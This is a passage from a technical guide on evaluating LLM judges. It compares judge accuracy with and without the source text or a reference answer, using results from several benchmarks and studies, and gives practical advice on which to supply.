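5. Compare the judge's verdicts with the human labels, both without ties and with each tie counted as half right. The difference can be large: in Landesberg's 7,000 pairs, pointwise scores agreed with the labels 75% of the time where the judge didn't tie, but only about 60% with ties included. Report close pairs separately, and add kappa if most labels point the same way.
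6. Group the pairs by score gap and calculate how often people prefer the higher-scoring response in each group. A curve can replace the groups if there are few labels. Sood fitted one to GPT-4.1-nano's scores, and it put the chance of really being better at about 60% for a gap of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale and 89% for a gap of 0.5. Those labels came from GPT-5 and many of the pairs mixed different prompts, so each new judge and dataset needs its own curve. The smallest gap at which people agree often enough becomes the threshold for accepting a label.
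7. Repeat the test when the judge model, the prompt or the source of the responses changes.

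## Does seeing the source text make the judge more accurate?

A judge that can read the source text is usually better at telling faithful responses from unfaithful ones. In several tests, it improved mostly by flagging correct text as wrong less often. On some long documents, it hardly improved.

### Why a wrong answer can look faultless

RAGTruth is a collection of answers that language models wrote from retrieved passages, in which human annotators marked the errors. In one case a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they gave no way to determine the cost. The annotators marked this reply as contradicting its source.

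Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, showed a judge the reply alone three times, and it flagged no problems in any of them. The reply is fluent and careful, and it declines to guess, which is right when the passages don't contain the answer. When the judge also had the passages, it flagged that the first one "provides a range for the cost of a second floor addition" (100 to 300 dollars per square foot, and possibly as much as 500).

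Knowing more about building costs would not have helped the judge, because the reply makes a claim about the passages. A judge can catch some other errors without a document, such as a wrong capital for Australia, if it already knows the right answer. But it cannot tell a correct response from an incorrect one when the difference depends on information that is in neither its input nor its own knowledge.

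To see what this does to accuracy, imagine the same reply in two situations. In one the passages give a price, so the reply is faulty, and in the other they don't, so it is sound. A judge that reads only the reply gets identical input both times and flags it with the same probability $f$. It catches a share $f$ of the faulty replies and leaves alone a share $1-f$ of the sound ones. Balanced accuracy is the mean of those two shares:

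$$\frac{f + (1-f)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}$$

Accuracy is at chance level whatever the value of $f$. A stricter prompt or a stronger model can change how often the judge flags the reply, but can't make it right more often across the two situations. Kumar and colleagues connect this to the data-processing inequality, a theorem in information theory that processing a signal can't add information about where it came from.

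A judge's accuracy can be above 0.5 even without the source text, because most real errors can be noticed in some other way. The wording may be odd, the answer may contradict itself, or the judge's training data may have covered the subject. How far accuracy rises above 0.5 has to be measured.

### The same judge with and without the source

Kumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the same items with and without the source, keeping the sampling settings and the rest of the prompt the same. The model voted three times on each item in each condition. Its prompt usually named the kinds of error to look for, so even without the source it had more guidance than many judges in use.

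The results below come from three public, labelled collections. In LLM-AggreFact, people labelled claims from eleven datasets as supported or unsupported by a document. FRANK has news summaries with a factuality label for every sentence. HaluEval pairs correct and invented outputs for the same question, dialogue or document. Each cell gives the result without the source text, then with it.

| Material | Faulty items flagged | Sound items flagged | Balanced accuracy |
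|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact, 1,100 claims | 58% → 74% | 43% → 15% | 0.575 → 0.795 |
| FRANK, 632 sentences | 93% → 84% | 80% → 31% | 0.565 → 0.769 |
| HaluEval, questions | 83% → 85% | 54% → 15% | 0.645 → 0.852 |
| HaluEval, dialogues | not reported | not reported | 0.614 → 0.639 |
| HaluEval, long-document summaries | not reported | not reported | 0.689 → 0.700 |

The paper doesn't state the LLM-AggreFact shares of faulty items, which follow from the other two columns.

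On FRANK the article did not help the judge find more errors. It found slightly fewer, and the drop was statistically significant. What changed was the false accusations, which fell from 80% of the correct sentences to 31%. Without the article, the judge flagged faulty and correct sentences at nearly the same rate, much as in the worked example with a high $f$. (A human-written reference summary placed beside the article cancelled most of the improvement.)

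Without the source, the judge was too suspicious of these summaries, whereas the house extension example might suggest it would be too lenient. A developer who looked only at the share of errors it caught would have thought it excellent, because that measure ignores correct summaries wrongly flagged. The pattern was almost the same for answers to HaluEval's questions. On LLM-AggreFact, seeing the document helped the judge both catch errors and accept correct text, and balanced accuracy rose in all eleven datasets.

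### A more expensive judge did not close the gap

If judges make mistakes because they can't see the source text, paying for a better model should help little. Kumar and colleagues tested this by comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus costs 17 times as much as Gemini per input token and 10 times as much per output token. On LLM-AggreFact without the documents, balanced accuracy was 0.575 for Gemini, 0.565 for Haiku and 0.587 for Opus. With the documents, the lowest of the three scores was 0.775.

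They repeated the comparison on 300 RAGTruth answers, 250 of which contained errors. Each judge had to quote any errors it found, and RAGTruth's own scoring rule compared the quotations with the marked errors. The resulting F1 score is high only if the judge quotes most of the marked text and little else. Opus scored 0.217 without the source passages, while the much cheaper Gemini scored 0.336 with them.

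Model quality still mattered when the judge had the passages, with Haiku scoring 0.379 and Opus 0.476. On LLM-AggreFact, though, the three judges scored within 0.02 of one another even with the documents, so paying for a more expensive judge improved the score very little.

The same group also tried a small model that only estimates whether one statement follows from another. They linked its estimates for each claim and source sentence into a graph and used the pattern in the graph to identify errors. On 390 RAGTruth answers, this method found 93% of the marked errors, compared with 92% for Gemini given the same passages, and produced a quarter fewer false positives. It failed on summaries, flagging 92% of the correct ones because it treated paraphrases as errors.

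Three judges from two companies are a small sample. The researchers stopped testing a fourth, Claude Sonnet 5, after 30 answers because of the cost. Accuracy without the source barely differed among the three models, but a model with much broader knowledge could still do better on public facts.

Checking the answer for internal contradictions was not an adequate substitute for the source either. In a larger RAGTruth sample, where most answers were internally consistent, Gemini judged the answers without seeing the passages. Adding the check reduced false alarms from 12.4 to 4.3 per error-free answer, but it also reduced the share of errors found from 65% to 30%.

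### How many more errors the judge finds

That larger sample had 400 answers with 562 marked errors. The main result is that the judge found 366 of the errors without the passages and 514 with them. Both numbers depend on what counts as finding an error, because the judge writes its complaints in free text and each complaint has to be matched to a marked error.

The figures above use the generous rule, under which a small language model decides whether the judge's complaint identifies the error. The strict rule gives credit if the complaint quotes text that overlaps the error. Under that rule, the judge found 95% of the errors without the passages and 92% with them, so seeing the passages no longer helped.

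Both rules have a weakness. Under the strict rule, a judge that quotes most of an answer and objects to its tone would get credit for errors it never noticed, and a judge without the passages does quote a lot. The generous rule avoids this but relies on another model's opinion. No person checked the decisions, but when a model from a different company repeated the matching on a sample, it agreed with at least 92% of the RAGTruth decisions. Deliberately mismatched complaints and errors were accepted only 1% of the time.

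The generous rule is probably closer to the truth, but "40% more errors" is too precise to rely on. The LLM-AggreFact and HaluEval results avoid this problem because the judge's verdicts could be compared directly with the labels. The FRANK results did need matching, but an earlier run with the strict rule gave similar balanced accuracies, 0.59 without the article and 0.79 with it.

### Where the source adds little

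On HaluEval's long-document summaries, balanced accuracy rose by only 0.011 when the judge saw the source, which is within the margin of error. The judge apparently couldn't use the evidence it was given. Kumar and colleagues tried two fixes, but neither improved accuracy. Asking the judge to restate the document before judging lowered balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665, even though the restatements were mostly faithful. Picking out the most relevant sentences in advance changed it from 0.692 to 0.680.

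The source also matters less when the error is visible in the response. Before scoring, the researchers sorted 49 categories of error by where the evidence for them lies. Giving the judge the source raised the share of errors it found by an average of 21 percentage points when the evidence was entirely outside the response, and lowered it by 10 when the evidence was entirely inside. This pattern depends on two sets of translations from English. In these, the source lowered the share of errors found by 7 points for German and 11 for Russian, perhaps because the judge paid more attention to meaning and less to the quality of the language.

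A developer who cares about both faithfulness and style could score them in separate calls and supply the source only for faithfulness. The study did not test this arrangement, but it follows from the finding that seeing the source made the judge more accurate on faithfulness and less accurate on style.

### Which text, how much of it and in what form

To test whether any extra context would help, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the passages for a different RAGTruth item, similar in length and type. False positives rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The share of annotated errors it found also rose, from 61% to 76%, because a judge that flags more will flag more real errors by chance. With the right passages, it found 92% and made 7.5 false positives. A pipeline that attaches the wrong document to some responses could therefore look like an improvement to anyone who counts only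 the errors caught.

Irrelevant documents did much less harm when the judge also had the right one. With 2, 5 and 10 irrelevant documents added, the judge found 90%, 89% and 87% of errors, down from 92%. If retrieval is uncertain, it is safer to include a few extra documents than to risk leaving out the right one.

Without the source, seeing the question can make a judge less accurate. On HaluEval, a judge given the question and answer flagged 54% of correct answers, while one given only the answer flagged 20%. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question prompts the judge to generate its own answer and mark down anything different. The wording of the two prompts also differed, so the question may not be the whole cause. The measured benefit of the source therefore depends on which judge is used for comparison. Adding the source raised balanced accuracy by 0.21 over the judge given the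 question and answer, but by only 0.06 over the judge given the answer alone.

The judge needs surprisingly little of the source. On 166 RAGTruth answers to questions, the researchers kept only the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11% of the text, and compared this with other ways of presenting the same passages:

| What the judge received | Marked errors found | False accusations per error-free answer |
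|---|---|---|
| Full source | 92.7% | 3.36 |
| Nearest 11% only | 90.8% | 3.73 |
| Everything except the nearest 11% | 87.0% | nearly three times the full-source rate |
| Full source, numbered sentences, a citation for every complaint | 92.2% | 2.88 |
| Links between claims and evidence, written out as text | 97.9% | 18.39 |

Given only the nearest sentences, the judge found 98% of the errors it found with the full source. The result still missed the target the researchers had set in advance, because false accusations rose slightly. Removing those sentences mainly increased false accusations, as withholding the article did on FRANK. Short extracts can save money when the source is long and the judge charges by the token, but the failed attempt on HaluEval's summaries is a reason to test them first.

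Of the improvements in the table, numbering the sentences and requiring a citation takes the fewest resources, and it shows a human reviewer where to look. The evidence for it is weak because it comes from a single run with one judge, and only 33 of the answers were free of errors. Across those 33, the drop from 3.36 to 2.88 complaints per answer amounts to about 16 fewer complaints in total.

In this experiment, averaged over the possible combinations of inputs, the source text accounted for the whole improvement in finding errors, while a list of what counts as an error reduced false positives the most, by 3.59 per error-free answer. The researchers ran this breakdown after a planned one, which also included the type of judge, did not show the predicted result. It is a reasonable guide to writing a prompt, but weaker evidence than the comparisons of judging with and without the source.

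### When a system revises its answers on the judge's feedback

A judge's false complaint does more harm when a model acts on it. Kumar and colleagues sent the judge's complaints back to the model that wrote the response, let it revise once, and scored the result automatically, without a judge. In a control condition, the model was told to revise but received no complaints. The table gives the share of requirements met or answers correct.

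| | Following instructions (IFEval) | Answering questions (HaluEval) | Arithmetic (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback from a judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Feedback from a judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No feedback, told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Correct verdicts from the automatic checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

IFEval consists of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword. Here the instruction serves as the source text. With feedback from a judge that had not seen the instruction, the model fixed 90 requirements and broke 331. With no feedback, it fixed 98 and broke 56. The feedback therefore led the model to break about six times as many requirements without fixing more. In a three-round version on 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 73%, then 71%,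 then 68%.

Few developers would hide the whole instruction from a judge, so that result overstates the ordinary risk. In a more realistic variant, the judge saw the user's request but not the requirements on format, length and keywords, which are often in a separate system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. On HaluEval, the judge saw the question but not the source knowledge, which is a common setup. The loss there was 4 points, hardly different from the 3 points lost without any feedback.

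Criticism from a judge that saw the instruction raised the IFEval score by 4 points, but in the control condition, telling the model to revise without any criticism raised it by almost 3. In arithmetic, the control made 69 of 265 correct solutions wrong, presumably because the model had nothing new to check and treated the request as a sign that its answer was wrong. Anyone who uses a judge's criticism to improve responses should run this control, or they may credit the judge with gains that come from a second attempt alone.

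When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the judge, feedback given without the source again caused losses, this time of 9, 7 and 4 points on the three tasks. With the source, Haiku's feedback produced gains of 7, 16 and 6 points, far more than Gemini's. The harm from leaving out the source therefore seems fairly general, but the benefit of including it depends on how well the judge uses it.

### Evidence from other groups

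Independent confirmation would be useful. All three authors work at one company, Hosho. They wrote down 83 predictions with pass marks before the runs. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met their mark and 50 went in the predicted direction. To their credit, they published every miss. Most of the successes were simple contrasts, such as the judge doing better with the source than without. Most of the failures were attempts to derive the size of an effect from a theory of control systems. The predictions were kept in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't verify that they were written before the runs.

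Two experiments from 2024 compared judges with and without access to the source text, as part of research on whether debates between strong models can help a weaker judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked difficult questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens, each with two possible answers. A model judge was right 48% of the time without the story, about the same as guessing, and 92.5% of the time with it.

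This gain is twice the largest in the table of Hosho's results, probably because general knowledge doesn't help a judge with the plot of an obscure story. It also shows that length alone doesn't stop a judge from using the source text. HaluEval's long documents may have been harder because checking a summary means finding evidence for every sentence, whereas a question about a plot points to one part of the text.

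In the debate condition, two models that had read the story argued for opposite answers and supplied quotations that a program checked against the text. The judge, which saw only the debate, answered correctly about 76% of the time, recovering roughly 60% of the gap. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) point out in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that in that experiment the quotations alone helped more than quotations and arguments together. This fits the finding that a few well-chosen sentences can give a judge most of the benefit of seeing the source.

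Kenton and colleagues tested four judges on three sets of questions, and every judge did best when it read the article directly. Even the weakest, a 7-billion-parameter model, gained more from the article than from a debate between stronger models. The results on two of the sets are less convincing. One used questions about Wikipedia articles, which a judge may be able to answer from memory. In the other, the "article" was an expert's explanation of the correct answer, which is closer to a reference answer than to a source.

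A judge can see the source and still be poor at comparing responses. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 response pairs. The judge always receives the source, so the benchmark can't measure how much the source helps, but it does show which mistakes judges still make with it. The judge sees each pair in both orders and has to choose the better response both times, so guessing scores 25%.

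The best model they tested, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. That was in early 2025 and newer models may well do better, so the differences between types of pair are more useful than the total:

- When one response wrongly claimed that the source had no answer, as in the house extension case, o1 chose correctly 96% of the time. When the source really had no answer and the other response invented one, it chose the honest refusal only 48% of the time.
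- It picked the more faithful response for 84% of the pairs that answered questions, but for only 59% of the pairs of summaries.
- When two answers to a question were equally faithful and complete and the shorter one should have won, it scored 15%. That is worse than guessing and suggests a real preference for length.

Changing the prompt partly fixed the last problem. The standard prompt told judges to consider faithfulness first, then completeness, then conciseness. When Xu and colleagues told o1 to prioritise conciseness alone, its score on those pairs rose from 15% to 64%. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model specifically to judge made another problem worse, reducing how often it chose the correct refusal from 43% of cases to 22%. The researchers suspect that the judge's training data contained few pairs in which a refusal was the better response.

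Some correct verdicts also came with the wrong reasons. For six of the judges, GPT-4o checked whether the explanation for each correct choice relied on the criterion that actually separated the responses. Accuracy fell by about 20 points when only the choices that passed this check counted as correct. The drop was fairly small for refusals and faithfulness but larger for completeness and conciseness. A correct preference label on a familiar kind of pair is therefore weak evidence that the judge will label a different kind correctly.

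Accuracy also tended to fall as the source and the responses grew longer, and response length mattered more. Some of this effect may come from the conciseness pairs, which include many of the longest responses and were the hardest for other reasons. A majority vote among three judges rarely beat the best of the three, and taking ten votes from the same judge rarely helped either.

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) describes an official split of this benchmark, with 1,600 pairs for training and 400 for testing. Both sets contain the same kinds of pair, built in the same ways, so the test score of a judge trained on the training set is a weaker guide to how it will do with a developer's own documents. Readers of published scores therefore need to check whether the judge was trained on that set.

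## Giving the judge a reference answer

Many requests, such as those for a cover letter or an explanation of compound interest, come without a source text, but developers can still give the judge a reference answer. Reference answers made judges more accurate in most of the tests described below, but clearly less accurate on one set of news summaries and one set of story endings.

### Telling the judge what the reference is for

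The easiest way to use a reference answer is to paste it into an existing prompt. A prompt in LLMBar, an instruction-following benchmark, does this, labelling the reference as the output of a strong AI assistant but not telling the judge how to use it. The prompt in HREF, a benchmark with human-written instructions and reference responses, gives the judge more specific instructions. It tells the judge to compare each response with the human one for format, naturalness and factual accuracy, but also asks for a preference based on "aesthetics".

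Shi and colleagues wrote two prompts that make the reference the main basis for judging. RefEval describes the reference as an effective and factually correct answer to the same instruction. The judge has to check facts against it, assess how closely each response matches it, and mark down content that goes beyond it. With RefMatch, the judge chooses solely by which response is more similar to the reference. Shared words or formatting don't count as a match if the response fails to follow the instruction.

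They tested the prompts on 1,385 pairs of responses with human preferences. The pairs came from MT-Bench, part of HREF, both halves of LLMBar, and InstruSum, a set of summaries written to specific requests. In the adversarial half of LLMBar, the worse response has an attractive tone or layout that might mislead a judge. Eleven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters judged every pair in both orders. GPT-4o, which is stronger than any of them, wrote the reference answers.

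| Prompt | Reference answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, basic | none | 72.3% |
| Shi and colleagues' own | none | 73.7% |
| LLMBar with a reference | pasted in | 74.0% |
| HREF with a reference | some guidance | 74.8% |
| RefMatch | pick the more similar response | 77.7% |
| RefEval | use as the standard | 79.1% |

RefEval beat the basic prompt by 6.8 points, but part of that gain comes from better general instructions. It beat Shi and colleagues' own reference-free prompt by 5.4 points. This is a fairer estimate of what a well-used reference adds, because the two prompts are almost the same apart from the reference and the lines on how to use it. Pasting the reference into LLMBar's prompt added only 1.7 points.

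RefEval's gain over the reference-free prompt was largest on HREF (7.3 points) and the adversarial half of LLMBar (7.1). The gain on MT-Bench was 5.8 points, mainly because the reference-free prompt did badly there. HREF's prompt, also without a reference, reached 76.5% on that benchmark, compared with 76.7% for RefEval.

A reference also helped when the judge scored each response separately, which is necessary for calculating a score gap. With ratings from 1 to 5, average accuracy across the 11 judges rose from 67.8% to 73.6%. The two prompts also differed in their general instructions, so the reference may not account for all of the improvement.

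### Which judges gain

Weak judges gained most, as this selection from the 11 shows:

| Judge | Basic prompt | Own prompt, no reference | RefEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.0% | 61.2% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.1% | 72.3% | 77.5% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 65.6% | 63.7% | 73.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 80.8% | 80.8% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 81.5% | 83.3% | 82.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 79.4% | 83.4% | 84.6% |
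| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.2% | 85.6% | 85.9% |

Mistral 7B improved by 22.6 points in total, 14.2 of which came from the better prompt without a reference. For Llama 3 8B, the prompt accounted for 12.2 of 17.4 points. So it makes sense to improve a weak judge's instructions before obtaining reference answers. The reference made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 70B, and Qwen 2.5 14B did slightly worse with it.

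A strong model's answer can give a weak judge knowledge it lacks. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) used finance questions, such as how to report an ownership interest in another company, to study what happens when a judge can't answer the question itself. Without a correct reference, the judges agreed well with experts only on questions the judges could answer correctly.

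A model grading its own answers has the same problem, because it is likely to repeat its mistakes. In *SAGE* (2025), GPT-3.5 graded its own answers to AmbigQA, a set of factual questions, and estimated its accuracy at 81%. When it could search for evidence first, its estimate was 64%. Comparing the answers with reference answers gave an F1 score of 63%, but F1 is not the share of correct answers, so the close match is only a rough check.

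If references help by giving the judge knowledge it lacks, a judge should gain little from a reference it wrote itself. Shi and colleagues' results for GPT-4o roughly fit this. Its average accuracy was 86.8% with their reference-free prompt and 87.6% when it used its own answers as references. On HREF, its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 90.7%.

Knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 71.0% to 73.5% with references from GPT-4o, and to 73.1% with references from Tulu 2 7B, an older model of the same size. Perhaps any reasonable answer helps a small judge focus on what the instruction requires. Tulu's references barely helped Llama 3.1 70B, whose accuracy rose from 83.2% to 83.4%. The paper's text gives the baseline as 80.3%, which makes this gain look larger, but that figure matches Llama's score on the adversarial half of LLMBar alone.

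Shi and colleagues also conclude that human-written references can improve strong judges, but their evidence is thin. One of the researchers corrected 23 of the 319 GPT-4o references for the adversarial half of LLMBar, without seeing the responses. GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge then rose from 86.8% to 88.4%, or about five pairs, and GPT-4.1's rose from 86.7% to 88.6%. But the 23 were chosen at random from cases that GPT-4o had judged wrongly, so any change in its verdicts on them could only raise its accuracy. Elsewhere the paper gives GPT-4o's accuracy with the uncorrected references as 88.9%, higher than the corrected result.

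References also raised the rate of agreement between judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. This is weaker evidence than the gain in accuracy, because judges that rely on the same reference will also repeat its mistakes.

### From better labels to a better model

Shi and colleagues then used the method to build preference pairs. They trained two models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, on the 60,000 instructions of UltraFeedback:

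1. DeepSeek-V3 wrote a reference answer to every instruction, which cost about 40 dollars in total.
2. The model learned to imitate these answers through supervised fine-tuning.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote five responses to each instruction.
4. The same model, now acting as the judge, compared every two of the five with the RefEval prompt. That takes ten comparisons per instruction, or 600,000 in all.
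5. The response with the best average result became the chosen one and the response with the worst became the rejected one.
6. The model trained on these pairs with standard DPO.

The ten comparisons cover each pair of the five responses once, in only one order, so position bias can affect these labels more than it affected the accuracy test, where the judges compared each pair in both orders. Keeping only the best and worst responses helps, because an error between two middling ones doesn't change the training pair.

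For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure once with their reference-free prompt and once with ArmoRM, a separately trained reward model, in place of the judge. The table shows win rates against GPT-4's answers, and the AlpacaEval rates are corrected for length.

| | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
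| After imitating the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then DPO, judge without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then DPO, judge with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then DPO, ArmoRM | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

Showing the judge the references added between 2.3 and 5.6 points, though on Arena-Hard the margins of error overlap for both models. Most of the total improvement came earlier, from imitating DeepSeek's answers and from doing DPO at all. Still, the gain takes little extra work for a developer who already has the reference answers, and the method matched a reward model that others had trained on a large amount of preference data.

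Both benchmarks are also scored by LLM judges, GPT-4 Turbo for AlpacaEval and GPT-4o for Arena-Hard. DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, so a judge that rewards closeness to DeepSeek's answers may teach the model whatever earns DeepSeek high scores from those two judges, including its style. Copying words isn't enough to produce the gain. When the researchers picked the training pairs by word overlap with the reference (the ROUGE score), Llama reached only 56.4 on AlpacaEval, compared with 67.5 when a judge without references picked them. But style involves more than word overlap, and only human raters could show how much of the improvement is real.

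The run with weaker references is harder to interpret. Llama went through the same steps, but the references came from GPT-4o-mini instead of DeepSeek-V3. Llama scored 44.4 on AlpacaEval when the judge had references and 42.6 when it did not. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 58.3 and 41.7 respectively. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works with weaker references too. However, the references added 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard, while the stronger ones had added about 5 on each. That difference is strange, and I would want to see the result repeated. The weaker references also lowered Llama's scores mainly before any judging, since imitating them left it at 28.7 on AlpacaEval, compared with 53.9 for the stronger ones.

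### When a correct reference does harm

Kumar and colleagues also tested reference answers using FRANK, which has a human-written summary of every news article. They gave the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, this summary either instead of the article or alongside it, and asked it to find errors in 310 other summaries. Precision in this table is the share of the judge's complaints that concern a sentence with a real error.

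| What the judge received | Correct sentences flagged | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the summary to be judged | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

The article raised precision by 0.195. Adding the reference removed 0.160 of that gain, or 82%, and 74% of the gain in balanced accuracy. Two repeats with fresh judgements gave nearly the same results, so random variation between calls is not the cause.

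As in the earlier example of the bridge, a judge that relies on a reference can mark down a correct detail that the reference omits. This is likely with news summaries, because two good summaries of one article leave out different things. A judge with the article could check such details, but apparently it often doesn't. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge relies on the reference because comparing two short texts takes less work than searching a long one, but they did not test this.

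The reference helped on HaluEval, where each question has one correct answer. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.852 with the supporting knowledge alone and 0.919 with the reference alone. Adding the reference to the knowledge raised accuracy by 0.051, to about 0.90, so even here the judge did no better with both than with just the reference.

Part of that advantage arises because the correct answers in HaluEval repeat the reference, so the judge only has to match two short texts. It wrongly flagged just 4% of these answers. The share of wrong answers it caught is a fairer measure, and rose only from 85% with the knowledge to 88% with the reference. The researchers added this experiment after their planned ones, but it gave the same result in three runs.

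### Does the number of acceptable answers explain it?

Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and harms when it is one of many. This is plausible, because a response that disagrees with the reference is wrong if the question has a single right answer, whereas two good stories can have nothing in common. But two datasets can't establish the rule, and the results of Shi and colleagues seem at first to contradict it, since a reference improved accuracy on all five of their datasets, including one of summaries.

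In *RevisEval*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 as a judge on six tasks, with and without the usual reference. They measured how similar the reference was to the responses using BERTScore, which compares meaning as well as wording. Low similarity suggests that many different answers are acceptable. They then divided GPT-4's performance with the reference by its performance without it, so a value above 1 means the reference helped.

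| Task | Similarity of reference and responses | Performance with reference ÷ without |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 65 | 1.20 |
| Describing data in words | 59 | 0.98 |
| MT-Bench conversations | 25 | 1.00 |
| News summaries (SummEval) | 24 | 1.02 |
| AlpacaFarm instructions | 13 | 0.95 |
| Story endings | 13 | 0.74 |

The two columns have a rank correlation of 0.77, but six tasks are too few to rule out chance. Nearly all the pattern comes from translation and story endings. Across the other four tasks, the similarity drops from 59 to 13 while the effect of the reference stays near zero. On story endings, the reference did even more harm to a fine-tuned Llama judge with 8 billion parameters. Its Kendall correlation with human ratings, where 1 means identical rankings, fell from 0.26 to 0.09 when it was given a human-written ending.

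Some of Shi and colleagues' results fit the same explanation. They left the brainstorming and open questions out of HREF, partly because these are more subjective, and kept tasks such as classification and extraction, which have fewer acceptable answers. That may be why HREF showed the largest gain. In the training experiment, references helped both models substantially on coding and mathematics. They helped Qwen less on creative tasks, though Llama improved considerably on those too.

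The summarisation results are the hardest to explain by the number of acceptable answers. On InstruSum, RefEval raised accuracy from 71.0% to 74.5%, although many summaries could satisfy each request. The requests specify length, style or focus, which narrows the choice, but surely not to one answer. The number of acceptable answers also can't explain why a reference helped slightly on SummEval but did so much harm on FRANK, since both contain news summaries.

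The judge's different tasks probably explain much of this. On FRANK, it decided whether each sentence was wrong, so a judge that became stricter about everything did badly. On InstruSum, it chose between two summaries, so strictness that affected both equally cancelled out. The comparison suffers only if the better summary contains more of the details that the reference omits, which can easily happen when that summary is more thorough.

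The prompt may also matter. Shi and colleagues found that the same reference helps much more when the prompt tells the judge how to use it, and Kumar and colleagues did not compare different instructions for using the reference summary. I doubt that RefEval would solve the problem on FRANK, because it tells the judge to discourage content that goes beyond the reference, which was the judge's mistake there. An instruction to use the reference as an example and accept anything the article supports would be a better candidate, but none of these papers tested one.

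If one reference is too narrow, several should help. Shi and colleagues had the judge decide several times, each time with a reference from a different model, and took the majority verdict. This raised RefEval's accuracy on four datasets from 78.2% to 78.9%. Putting three references into one prompt did not help. Two versions of this scored 76.2% and 74.8%, while RefMatch with one reference scored 77.0%.

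### Adapting the reference to the response

For open-ended tasks, Zhang and colleagues' RevisEval makes a new reference for each judgement. A model improves the response according to the instruction and the scoring criteria, and the judge then scores the original with the improved version as its reference. For a pair, RevisEval picks one response at random to improve and shows the model the other as a guide. The judge then compares both original responses with the improved version.

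In one example, the task is to classify the words "happy" and "joyful". One response is "Happy -> Emotions" and the other is "Emotions". GPT-4 answered that the words are synonyms. When given that answer as the reference, the judge faulted both responses for not mentioning synonyms and picked the first, which leaves out "joyful". With the adapted reference, "Emotions", the judge correctly picked the second.

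Across three datasets of response pairs, GPT-4 as the judge had these accuracies:

| Dataset | No reference | GPT-4's own answer | Adapted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 81.2% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| AlpacaFarm | 70.9% | 67.7% | 72.9% |
| LLMBar | 72.6% | 79.9% | 79.0% |

The adapted reference did best on the two more open-ended datasets. On LLMBar, where an instruction usually has one precise answer, GPT-4's direct answer was slightly better. The LLMBar column also shows that a judge can sometimes gain a lot from its own answer, although GPT-4o mostly did not in the later test. Working out an answer may help a model account for a requirement it would otherwise miss.

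The extra call for the revision seems worthwhile. A majority vote over three verdicts without a reference used more calls and scored 81.2%, 71.9% and 74.9%. On story endings, the adapted reference avoided the harm that the human-written one had done, and with it GPT-4's correlation with human ratings was slightly higher than with no reference.

The method is weak where faithfulness matters, because a reviser without the source text can't correct an invented detail that sounds plausible. In the example of the flooded bridge, it would have no reason to change "three piers in 1912". The false claim would then appear in the reference, and the judge would treat it as confirmed. Giving the reviser the source should help, but then the judge might as well have it too.

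### Reference, source, both or neither

The choice depends mainly on what would make a response wrong.

| Situation | What to give the judge |
|---|---|
| The question has one right answer and a reliable reference exists | The reference |
| The same, but responses add claims that the reference doesn't cover | Both |
| A summary or long answer has to be faithful to a text | The source, without a reference |
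| There is no source, the instruction is fairly precise, and the reference comes from someone more capable than the judge | The reference, with RefEval's kind of instructions |
| The task is open-ended, such as a story or a list of ideas | Neither, or an adapted reference |

The advice to give the judge both the reference and the source is the least certain. On HaluEval, the reference alone worked at least as well, but those answers were short and contained little else to check. For long answers, it is safer to ask the judge two separate questions, one checking the response's conclusion against the reference and the other checking its remaining claims against the source. The judge then can't rely on the reference to answer both.

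*FinTradeBench* (2026) follows the third row of the table for open-ended questions about finance. Although the benchmark has reference responses, its judge checks answers against the evidence available at the relevant date. The researchers validated the judge against blinded human ratings. For a new dataset, an inexpensive way to choose is to run the judge with each combination on the human-labelled sample described earlier and keep the combination that agrees best with the human labels.

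Whatever the task, a judge checking a pair's label must not use that pair's chosen response as the reference, even when it is a gold answer and the best one available. The judge would be comparing the chosen response with itself, so the score gap would be large even if the rejected response were equally good.

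## Scoring the same pairs with and without the source text

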